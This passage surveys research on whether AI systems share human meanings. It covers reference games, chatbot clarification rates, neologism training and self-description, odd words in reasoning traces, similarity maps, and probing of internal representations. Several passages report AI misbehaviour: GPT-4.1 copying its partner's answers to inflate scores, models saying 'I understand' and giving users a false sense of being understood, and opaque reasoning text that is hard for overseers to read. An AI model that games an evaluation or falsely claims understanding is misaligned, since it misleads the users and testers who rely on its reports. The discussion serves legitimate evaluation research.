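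The two copies of GPT-5 improved as they played together, going from many errors to almost none. GPT-5 and a person improved much more slowly. When people described figures to one another, 68% of their descriptions relied on comparing the figure to something, such as an ice skater. When GPT-5 described figures to its copy, only 5% of its descriptions did so, while 57% mixed comparisons with geometric detail and 38% were purely geometric. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures, as well as the ability to adapt, to form conventions. Agreement between two AI systems is therefore poor evidence that either would agree with a person.

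Zeng and colleagues set a harder task, in which the matcher had to put 12 baskets in the director's order and the partners could talk as much as they liked. The same person or system directed all four rounds. Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%, while two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pair started with the lowest accuracy and didn't improve, although they used the most words.

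Some of these failures came from losing track of the task rather than from problems with meaning. For example, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The researchers had also turned off the model's built-in reasoning mode to keep its replies fast, although they still prompted it to reason before each message or move. With that mode on, two copies of GPT-5.2 placed between 92% and 100% of the baskets correctly in the last round. Zeng and colleagues still see no sign of common ground in these games, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But they ran each version at most twice, and with 12 baskets a single mistake lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points, so the games can't show a trend in either direction.

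Pairs of models have also done poorly on tangrams in other research. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell found in 2025 that people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of leading models formed no comparable conventions.

#### Shared words without a shared history

Partners who use the same words for a figure may have agreed on them, or may simply have the same vocabulary. To tell which, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared real pairs with artificial ones. They matched a round from one pair with another pair's round about the same figure, at about the same stage of the game. Both speakers in an artificial pair had described the figure before, but never to each other. If artificial pairs share as many words as real ones, the overlap can't come from a common history.

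In real pairs of people, about one turn in five contained wording that both partners used for the figures. In the artificial pairs, hardly any turns did. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. GPT-5 wrote about 59 words a turn, compared with 7 for people, and any two descriptions as long as GPT-5's are likely to share some wording.

The game may have been too easy to show much benefit from a shared history. The pieces came in different colours, and the GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 96% of their first 20 rounds, leaving little room for improvement. Their sessions also ended whenever a model gave away the target's label, so each figure came up less than twice on average, compared with about four times for people. Testers should choose items that partners often get wrong at first and include artificial pairs as a control.

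A model may give long descriptions even when it shares the human concept. Talking takes people time and effort, but a model's usual training does not penalize wordiness. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes training a model to keep its messages short as well as to succeed. According to Jones and colleagues, the trained model formed conventions with human listeners. A test of shared meaning should therefore give more weight to accuracy and repairing misunderstandings than to length.

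#### Repair after a mistake

People catch many misunderstandings early because they say a little at a time. Imai and colleagues compared people with three models in PhotoBook, a game in which two partners exchange text messages to work out which photographs they both have. Over three rounds, people scored 16.6 out of 18 on average, using 338 words over 74 turns. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 15.0, using 800 words in only 15 turns, which left them fewer chances to notice a problem before moving on.

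Jones and colleagues checked whether directors were more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed. People were, and so was GPT-5 when it played with a copy of itself. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person, whether a description had worked had no reliable effect on reuse. It did have an effect in a later experiment, in which the prompt told GPT-5 to describe things more as people do, so the model can use this information.

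In the basket task, GPT-5.2 imitated the way people repair misunderstandings. It confirmed almost everything, often by repeating the whole description. Sometimes the partners seemed to have cleared up a confusion, but GPT-5.2 still placed the wrong basket. Some human matchers stopped asking it questions after noticing that its answers didn't help. A tester should therefore judge a repair by the system's next choice rather than by what it said beforehand.

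### Clarification in everyday use

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how often chatbot users had to explain what they meant. They used logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, two services that ran on OpenAI's models. They had GPT-4o-mini label each turn and checked a sample of the labels by hand. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns and reworded a request in another 5%, compared with 3% and 4% in a set of conversations where a person played the assistant. Some users gave up and started again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

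WildChat users had a 12% chance of signalling a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation, and a 30% chance in the turn right after they had signalled one. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but another possible reason is that some requests are hard to get right from beginning to end.

The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, whereas users asked the models to clarify something in 6% of theirs. This is the basis for the paper's claim that models are three times less likely than humans to ask. But the people who played the assistant also asked in only 2% of their turns. Their users rarely had to correct them, so 2% was presumably about enough. The more telling comparison is between how often the models asked and how often their users had to correct them. (Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shaikh and others, from 2024, as showing that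 language models presume common ground instead of building it.)

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, to test whether models ask questions at the right moments. A model should respond to some of the requests with a question and answer the others directly. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, while choosing at random would score 33%. The models almost never asked a question, so they were right 96% of the time when none was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

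The benchmark is somewhat strict, since it counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarifying, when many people would prefer a list of causes. But the failure to ask seems to be partly a habit. The researchers trained a second program to predict when a user would have trouble. When they used its predictions to tell a small Llama model to ask a question, the model's score rose to 54%.

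### Feeling understood

The models in these logs often produced phrases like "I understand", which Shaikh and colleagues think give users a false sense of being understood. Jones and colleagues' second experiment comes close to measuring this feeling separately from success at the task. They told GPT-5 to compare figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Participants rated this version above ordinary GPT-5 for helpfulness, taking their perspective, using shared history and adapting to them. They believed it was human in 59% of games.

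Accuracy also improved, but barely enough to be statistically reliable, and it stayed well below that of human pairs. Participants thought this version made more use of their shared history, but the most direct measure of that, the reuse of earlier words, didn't reliably improve.

People in Zeng and colleagues' basket task were not completely fooled by GPT-5.2. They gave it less than 3 points out of 5 for qualities such as capability and adaptability, while human partners scored between 4.25 and 4.88. People seem to judge a partner fairly well when they can see its mistakes, but they have less evidence in an ordinary chat. *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026) cites research by Liang and Banks that lists fluency among the things that make people feel an AI system shares their understanding, but a language model is fluent whether or not it has understood.

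### Names that extend no further

Partners can also succeed without sharing meaning. In PhotoBook, GPT-4.1 often copied its partner's answers, which raised its score whenever both players had the same correct answers. A tester can prevent copying from raising the score by giving the two players different correct answers.

Partners who play honestly can have a subtler form of the same problem. Suppose a museum curator and an AI system play a reference game with 12 old vessels and settle on "squat cup" for three of them. The curator uses the name for wide vessels with a handle, while the system uses it for any vessel with a wide base. If those three are the only vessels in the game that fit either description, the name will never cause a mistake. The pair's success shows that they use the name for the same three vessels, but not that they would agree on a new vessel.

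Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), who study teams of people and machines, argue in *Understanding Is a Process* that understanding comes in degrees and changes over time, so passing any single test proves little. They recommend a series of probes into how far a system has learned something and can interpret it, generalise it and act on it. A failure shows where understanding stops. The curator could check whether the system remembers which vessels are squat cups, can explain the name in other words, applies it to a new vessel and packs the right vessels in a box. Blaha and colleagues think that only probes in natural language can establish understanding. The basket task suggests that the packing test matters at least as much as the verbal ones, since GPT-5.2 could repeat a description perfectly and still place the wrong basket.

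People extend the names they agree on to new figures, at least a little. Ji and colleagues had 151 pairs of people describe 20 tangrams separately, play a reference game with 10 other tangrams, and then describe the original 20 again. The partners' descriptions of those 20 had become slightly more alike, although they had never discussed them. Partners extended names more to figures that looked more like the ones they had discussed. It was less certain that names they had used repeatedly carried over better than names they had used only once.

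#### A follow-up test with new items

The curator can adapt this design. Before the game, she sets aside 48 vessels that will not appear in it. About half should be squat cups by her own standard, and some should have only one of two features that went together in the game, such as a wide base without a handle. After the game, she and the system separately mark which of these vessels are squat cups. She gives no feedback at this stage, because that would teach the system the answers. The system needs the transcript of the game in its context, because the name exists only in that conversation and has not been trained into the model.

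She also gives the 48 vessels to a fresh copy of the system that knows the name "squat cup" but has not seen the game. Comparing the two copies shows how much the game contributed. The percentages in this table are invented, and show how often the system agrees with the curator:

| Vessels in the game | New vessels, after the game | New vessels, fresh copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
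| 100% | 60% | 60% | The agreed name covers only the original vessels |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | "Squat cup" already meant nearly the same to both |
| 100% | 95% | 60% | The game produced a meaning that extends to new vessels |

If she drew all 48 at random and the system agrees with her on every one, the upper bound on its rate of disagreement is about 6% by the 3/*n* rule. She should count separately any vessels she picked by hand.

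Finally, she should test repair by asking for "the squat cup on the left" when two squat cups are on that side. The system should ask which one she means. If it picks one without asking, she can say the choice was wrong and see whether it then asks a question or hands her the other cup.

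## Asking the system what a word means to it

The curator could also ask the system what "squat cup" means to it. But it would answer in other words, such as "wide" and "base", and she can't be sure what those mean to it either. She needs a way to check the answer before relying on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed one as part of a proposal to talk with AI systems partly in new words.

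### The case for new words

In their position paper on vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues proposed replacing familiar but misleading labels, such as "sentiment neuron", with new words. Researchers often hope to find something humanlike, and a new label reminds them that they still have to work out what it refers to.

They considered the objection that our existing vocabulary is enough because we can describe any new concept by combining old words. They replied that such a description may be possible but would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want short names. But if a long description can explain a concept, a new word only saves time afterwards, so the argument doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's title, that we can't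 understand AI using the words we have.

In one of their first experiments, the researchers gave Gemma, a small Google model, a word for its own idea of a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" the new word, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not" the new word, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest, so the word had picked up part of its standard. The scores differed modestly, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of request and 3.2 for the second.

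### Teaching a word and asking about it

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, turned this idea into a fuller method, again using a small Gemma model. It works as follows:

1. Collect examples of one behaviour, such as flattery. The researchers had a stronger model answer 700 questions three times each while flattering the user. Gemma's ordinary answers served as the contrast.
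2. Freeze the model, so that nothing it has already learned can change, and add one word to its vocabulary. Each word in the model has its own embedding, or list of numbers, and the new word starts with a copy of an existing word's, here "single" or "accurate".
3. Add "Give me a … answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap. Adjust the new word's numbers until the model becomes more likely to give the flattering answers.
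4. Ask the model what the word means. This is self-verbalization.
5. Put the model's description in place of the word, and measure whether the same behaviour follows on new questions.

For step 3, let *R*(*y*) be how much the log probability of an answer *y* has risen since training began. The training minimises

−log σ(β[*R*(flattering) − *R*(ordinary)]) − log σ(β*R*(flattering))

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls as the flattering answer gains on the ordinary one. The second falls as the flattering answer becomes more likely than it was at the start. Without the second term, training could succeed by making both answers less likely, as long as the ordinary one lost more.

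The model never receives a definition of the word, so any correct description must come from how training changed those numbers. Hewitt and colleagues sought descriptions by requesting synonyms and by asking Gemma twelve open questions, such as what tone it would use. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then condensed the twelve replies into one long instruction.

To compare behaviours measured in different units, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each method closed:

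share of gap closed = (score − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% ("detailed") |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% ("exact") |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% ("solitary") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% ("unmatched") |
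| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% ("ineffective") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% ("small") |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The descriptions did nearly as well on average, but single synonyms did poorly. Without "statement", the first synonyms would average 15%.

### Describing a behaviour and displaying it

Gemma's self-description failed most clearly for the new word trained to produce "like". The word raised the share of "like" in Gemma's answers from 0.3% of all words to 9.3%, while the long description raised it only to 3.1%. But the synonyms Gemma gave for the word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". These all fit "single", whose numbers were the new word's starting point. Gemma made a similar mistake in its longer replies, describing answers that contain one isolated thought. Many of these replies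 were full of "like", but none mentioned using it often.

Gemini's summary mentioned fillers such as "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked these up from Gemma's writing. If so, even the 32% came partly from Gemma's behaviour rather than from its description.

The perfect score for flattery may have a similar explanation. When the researchers asked Gemma what such answers are like, it once described them as robotic, formal and neutral, and twice as a playful way of avoiding a direct reply, often while praising the questioner. Its replies about tone came closer, and in one it promised to acknowledge the user's "exceptional intellect". Gemini's summary, however, began with an instruction to compliment the user warmly. A tester could notice the flattery too, so an interview like this is useful. But the 83% average measures what a capable reader can learn from twelve replies,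 and Gemma's own understanding of the word may be worse than that score suggests.

The score for wrong answers shows a weakness in the substitution check itself. The training examples were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. Gemini's summary told the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters, and to avoid complete sentences. That instruction scored 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, against 7.8 for the new word. Gibberish is certainly not a right answer, but it is very different from a confident false statement. A tester should therefore compare the two sets of answers in several respects, such as length and fluency as well as wrongness. (Scores above 100% also raise the average, although they mean that the answers overshot the examples. Counting them as 100% lowers the average for descriptions to 78%.)

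The influence of the starting word is easier to deal with. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. A tester could train the same behaviour several times from unrelated starting words and trust only the parts of the description that appear every time.

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal early run, the researchers trained a word to produce one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms for it. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and made up a pronunciation. The synonyms it gave included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

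According to Columbia University's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, the team first considered "lack" a failure because they had hoped for a word like "short" or "concise". But when they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, the instructions read "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

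The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about two thirds of the gap:

(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 27.1 / 41.7 ≈ 65%

The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4 even though it had never been trained on the new word. The Columbia summary adds that "lack" matched the new word's terse tone better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

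Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably cause the behaviour in machines but people see no connection to it. A tester who judged Gemma's list by eye would have rejected a word that worked. The tester could just as easily have accepted "detailed" as a synonym for a word that produces long answers, but asking for a detailed answer didn't make Gemma's replies any longer.

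It is less clear that "lack" means something different to Gemma than to people. The researchers tested the word in only one ungrammatical request, which is little evidence of how Gemma understands "a lack of rain". They also report no test with human writers. A person asked for "a lack answer" might guess that something should be missing and write very little, in which case the synonym isn't unique to machines. Two simpler explanations seem less likely. The model probably wasn't mistaking "lack" for part of "laconic", because the two words share none of the pieces into which the model splits text. Odd requests also don't always shorten the reply, since asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences.

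Two phrases may produce the same behaviour in different ways. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared prompts written by people with machine-generated prompts, many of which look like nonsense, and tentatively concluded that the machine-generated ones activate different pathways in the network. If a model gives the same answers when a word is swapped for its description, the two are interchangeable for that purpose, but the model may still not treat them as the same concept.

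### Larger models and harder concepts

Gemma-3-4B is a small model, and people already have plain words for all seven behaviours. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the training on another small model, Mistral 7B. A word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a word for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69.2%. Giving the model the instruction used to create the examples instead worked about as well for short answers (94.8%) and better for answers suited to schoolchildren (85.7%).

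Most of Mistral's synonyms were sensible, such as "succinct" for the first word and "childlike" for the second. But it also described the childlike answers with invented words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suggest that these were failed attempts to produce the new word. Hewitt and colleagues had prevented this by not allowing Gemma to produce its new words. Park and colleagues didn't check any of the descriptions by substitution, so we don't know whether "poornessily" would have worked as a substitute.

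A trained word may also trigger the intended behavior in familiar requests without working as flexibly as an ordinary word. When Hewitt and colleagues trained five words using a single form of request, the words closed 101% of the gap in that form, 75% across other wordings, and 52% when a request combined two of the new words. Training on sixteen forms of request, including negative ones, raised the latter two figures to 96% and 76%. So a tester should check that a new word works in varied sentences before asking the system what it means.

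The method matters most for concepts that have no human name. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to testing one with a word for answers that Gemini would be more likely to write than a reference answer. Gemma met this standard in 67% of cases when they used the word, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. But they tested self-descriptions only for the seven simple behaviours, where they already knew what a correct description would be. For a concept like the one behind AlphaGo's move 37, nobody could judge the description by reading it, so the substitution check would be almost the only evidence. According to the Columbia summary, researchers don't yet know when self-description works.

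Training a word requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of most leading systems don't give outsiders. This training may be unnecessary with stronger models. When Hewitt and colleagues defined new words by putting ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. A tester could teach a closed model a word this way and then ask about it, but the model could just describe the examples, which would still be in the prompt.

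### Checking a word that the system already has

The lawyer can use the substitution check on "second cousin" without training anything. She asks the system what it means by the term. Then, in fresh conversations, she asks it about the same family trees twice, once using "second cousin" and once using the system's own description instead. If the answers differ, the description doesn't match how the system uses the term.

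Even if the verdicts agree, the lawyer may still misunderstand the system's description. If the system counts only descent by birth, as Anna did, and describes second cousins as people who "have the same great-grandparents", it will probably leave out adopted children in both versions. The description is then accurate for the system, but the lawyer may take it to include those children. She should therefore give the same description and family trees to a colleague. If the colleague counts the adopted children, the lawyer has found a word in the description that the system and people read differently.

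### Odd words in written reasoning

Models also start using words in unfamiliar ways without anyone training them to. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in some models this text contains ordinary words where their usual meanings make no sense. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is about how to explain this. Contributors mention "marinade" and "illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and similar words in excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

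OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, found that 0.55% of the pieces of text in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, but they were more common when the reasoning broke down into repetitive loops.

Contributors disagree about what causes the odd words in o3's reasoning. Some think the words may carry meaning, but that their meanings drift during training because the developers reward the final answer and nothing keeps the reasoning close to ordinary usage, much as a person's private notes become unreadable to others. Others think much of the oddity is useless filler or the result of a badly designed training process, since models from other companies, including some more capable than o3, write far more readable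 reasoning. The first group replies that those companies may have trained their models to make the reasoning readable. The developers haven't published enough about their training to show which explanation is right.

Asking the model may not help either. One contributor observed that models seemed confused by these words in a user's message. Another objected that a model may handle a word differently in a message than in its own reasoning, so the confusion is weak evidence of how it uses the word when reasoning. A substitution test avoids this problem if the tester can edit the reasoning and let the model continue. She could delete "marinade" in many samples, or replace it with a plain word that seems to fit, and compare the final answers. If deleting the word changes nothing, it was probably filler. If deleting it makes the answers worse and the plain word restores them, she has a reasonable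 guess at what "marinade" was doing there.

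## Checking conversation against similarity judgements and internal representations

Deleting "marinade" and comparing the final answers tests the model without relying on how it explains the word. Researchers can also avoid relying on explanations by collecting many similarity judgements and computing from them how a system arranges its concepts. If they have access to the model itself, they can also read and change the numbers inside it.

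### The odd-one-out task

In an odd-one-out task, a person or model gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The task requires no definitions, and the third object affects which features of the other two matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which has more in common with milk.

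Researchers turn such choices into a map by giving every object a weight of zero or more on each of several dimensions. They measure the similarity of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the results, which gives the dot product. The two objects with the largest dot product form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses this rule to infer a neural network's choices from its internal numbers. The weights below are invented.

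| | Food | Drink | Furniture | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Table | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If we ignore colour, tomato and milk score 2 × 1 = 2, tomato and table score 2 × 0.5 = 1, and milk and table score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine score 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, which is more than either pair with the tomato, so the tomato is the odd one out. If we count colour, tomato and wine gain 4 points and reach 5, so milk is the odd one out. Two systems could agree completely about food, drink and furniture and still choose differently because only one gives weight to colour.

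In a real study the choices are known and the weights are not. People also don't always choose the same way, so researchers model the probability that objects *i* and *j* stay together when *k* is the third:

P = exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)]

For tomato, milk and table, without colour, the probability that the table is the odd one out is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰·⁵), or about 63%. A computer starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, so each object ends up with a few dimensions that people can often recognise, such as "food".

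#### Maps for people and for two models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) computed such maps, each with 66 dimensions, for people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. Their 1,854 everyday objects can form 1.06 billion sets of three. The researchers used about 4.7 million of these sets, which 12,340 people had already judged from photographs. Gemini also judged photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and a written description.

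| | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the map predicts (chance is 33%) | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Best possible prediction | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | – | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |
| Dimensions per object that explain most choices | 7 to 13 | 2 to 10 | 3 to 8 |

Answers to the same question vary, so even the best possible prediction of people's choices is well below 100% accurate. Testers can use this limit, which is not much more than two thirds, to judge how closely a system matches people.

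All three maps had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. Only the human map had dimensions for white, red and black, and people sometimes paired objects by colour where ChatGPT-3.5 paired them by meaning. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, for example into vegetables and frozen treats.

"Closely match" is a generous description, because Du and colleagues counted any pair of dimensions with a correlation above 0.4. At a correlation of 0.4, one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. A missing dimension also doesn't mean that the concept is missing. People know what a vegetable is, and the researchers suggest that they just group vegetables with food in this task. Similarly, ChatGPT-3.5 could surely have said that tomatoes are red. The researchers believe that a prompt emphasising an attribute such as "red" could make a model choose more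 as people do. So the task measures which attributes a system gives weight to when nobody tells it which ones matter, and a tester would have difficulty learning this from direct questions.

Other studies also find agreement well above chance but short of the human level. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people made the same choice for 47% of sets of materials. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used language models' representations to predict people's choices about objects, with accuracy below a ceiling of 67.67%.

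Good scores may become weaker evidence as developers start to aim for them. Du and colleagues proposed training models on odd-one-out questions with the human answers and the reasons behind them. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) presents a method for bringing models closer to dimensions derived from human behaviour, and tests it on the same task. A model that has learned to match people on 1,854 objects might not match them on others, so a tester would need some objects that the developers have never used.

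### Ratings of smell and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is. Six measured how much people experience it through particular senses, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with body parts such as the hands or torso.

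For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model resembled individual people less than those people resembled one another. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model resembled people less.

| Scales | Model as close to people as they are to one another |
|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

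All six successes on the sensory and motor scales were GPT-4's, and it also succeeded on all seven other scales. In rating how pleasant things are, every model agreed with individual people more closely than those people agreed with one another. Giving typical answers would be enough to produce this result, so it doesn't show that the models' concepts are more human than a person's. The prompt for excitement also included the words "how arousing human beings think each word is", and a system could predict people's ratings accurately even if it used the words differently itself.

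GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in these gains, and about 26% for the two Google models. The newer models presumably also differed in other ways, such as size, but size alone wouldn't explain why the gains were concentrated on visual scales. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) praise the study for helping to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses.

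All these models are now several generations old, so the results are a better guide to where to look for differences, especially in bodily movement, than to how large the differences are today.

### Trading detail for compression

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used word embeddings instead of questions. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, and collected embeddings for them from more than 40 models. They then used a standard algorithm to group the items by how close their embeddings were.

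Groups based on embeddings that ignore context scored about 0.45 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human categories and 1 is perfect agreement. The average rose to about 0.55 with the best layer of each model, where a layer is one of the successive steps in processing text. The models did much worse at matching human ratings of typicality, such as the rating of a robin as a more typical bird than a bat. For most models, the correlation with these ratings was below 0.2.

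To compare how efficiently people and models group things, Shani and colleagues used a score with two parts:

score = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. With eight items in one group, knowing the group reveals nothing, so complexity is 0. With two groups of four it is 1 bit, and with eight groups of one it is 3 bits. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and β sets how much spread counts towards the score. Fewer groups reduce complexity but usually increase spread, so a low score means the grouping balances the two efficiently.

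The models' groups scored as more efficient than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively and lose fine distinctions, whereas people keep detail that looks wasteful but helps them adapt to new situations. This may be right, but the score favours the models because the sorting algorithm chooses groups to keep embeddings close to their group's centre, while people formed categories such as "furniture" for other reasons.

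The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it came from embeddings that don't depend on context. A model may work out how typical something is only when a question requires it. Many models whose embeddings place robins and bats oddly would probably still say, if asked, that a robin is the more typical bird. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings outsiders can't obtain.

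### Reading internal numbers and changing them

An embedding is only the start of processing. As a model works through a family tree, it builds an internal representation, a pattern of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Suppose the developer of the lawyer's system wants to know whether the system takes adoption into account.

He records the internal numbers at one layer for 1,000 family trees, half of which include an adopted child. He then trains a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "adopted" if the total is high enough. The probe classifies 98% of new trees correctly. This shows that the internal numbers contain information about adoption, which is unsurprising because the word "adopted" is in the text, but it doesn't show that the system uses that information to decide who is a second cousin.

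To find out, he has to change the internal numbers just enough for the probe to output "not adopted", leave everything else alone and let the system finish. If the verdict changes, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the system was using the information. If the verdict stays the same, the system may not be using adoption, or it may hold the same information somewhere the change didn't reach.

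#### Spiders, ants and Spanish

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied both methods to Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated which direction of change in a model's internal numbers makes the model more likely to output that word, either immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to separate a general readiness to output the word from the word's role in any one text. They could then list the words a model was most ready to output at each point, including words it never output.

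One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal numbers, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

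A concept should also work in more than one kind of question. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in only 76, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words.

The clearest demonstration that probing isn't enough comes from an experiment with eight short passages that never mentioned what language they were in. While the model read questions about a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French".

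| Task | Was "Spanish" readable inside the model? | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | yes | The model says French |
| Name a famous author in that language | yes | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | yes | The model still writes Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | yes | The model still notices an inserted French sentence |

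A tester who read only the internal numbers would have concluded that the model used the same representation in all four tasks. The intervention showed that the representation affected only the first two, so the model must have had another way of keeping track of the language when it wrote.

A word can also be missing from the readout even when the model has the information. Claude broke lines of text at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Replacing lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not change where Claude broke lines.

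### Can a model report what is going on inside it?

A tester who knows what a model's internal representations contain can check what the model says about them. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it detected. While the model read this message, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its internal representations. In most trials the model reported the implanted word, and the word didn't appear elsewhere in its answer.

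So a model's reports can depend on its internal state rather than on guesses about what an AI system would say. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model can tell when it has nothing to report. In one trial, the researchers implanted nothing but started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The readout had shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so even this false report seems to have come from an internal state. Before relying on such reports, a tester would want to know how often the model claims to have detected something when nobody has implanted anything.

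A model's reports also seem to draw on a small part of its internal representations. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part they could build from a few of their word directions and the remainder. The first part made up about 6 or 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and replaced one part of that item's representation with the same part of another item's. The new item rose to the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the first part, and in 5% when they swapped the remainder.

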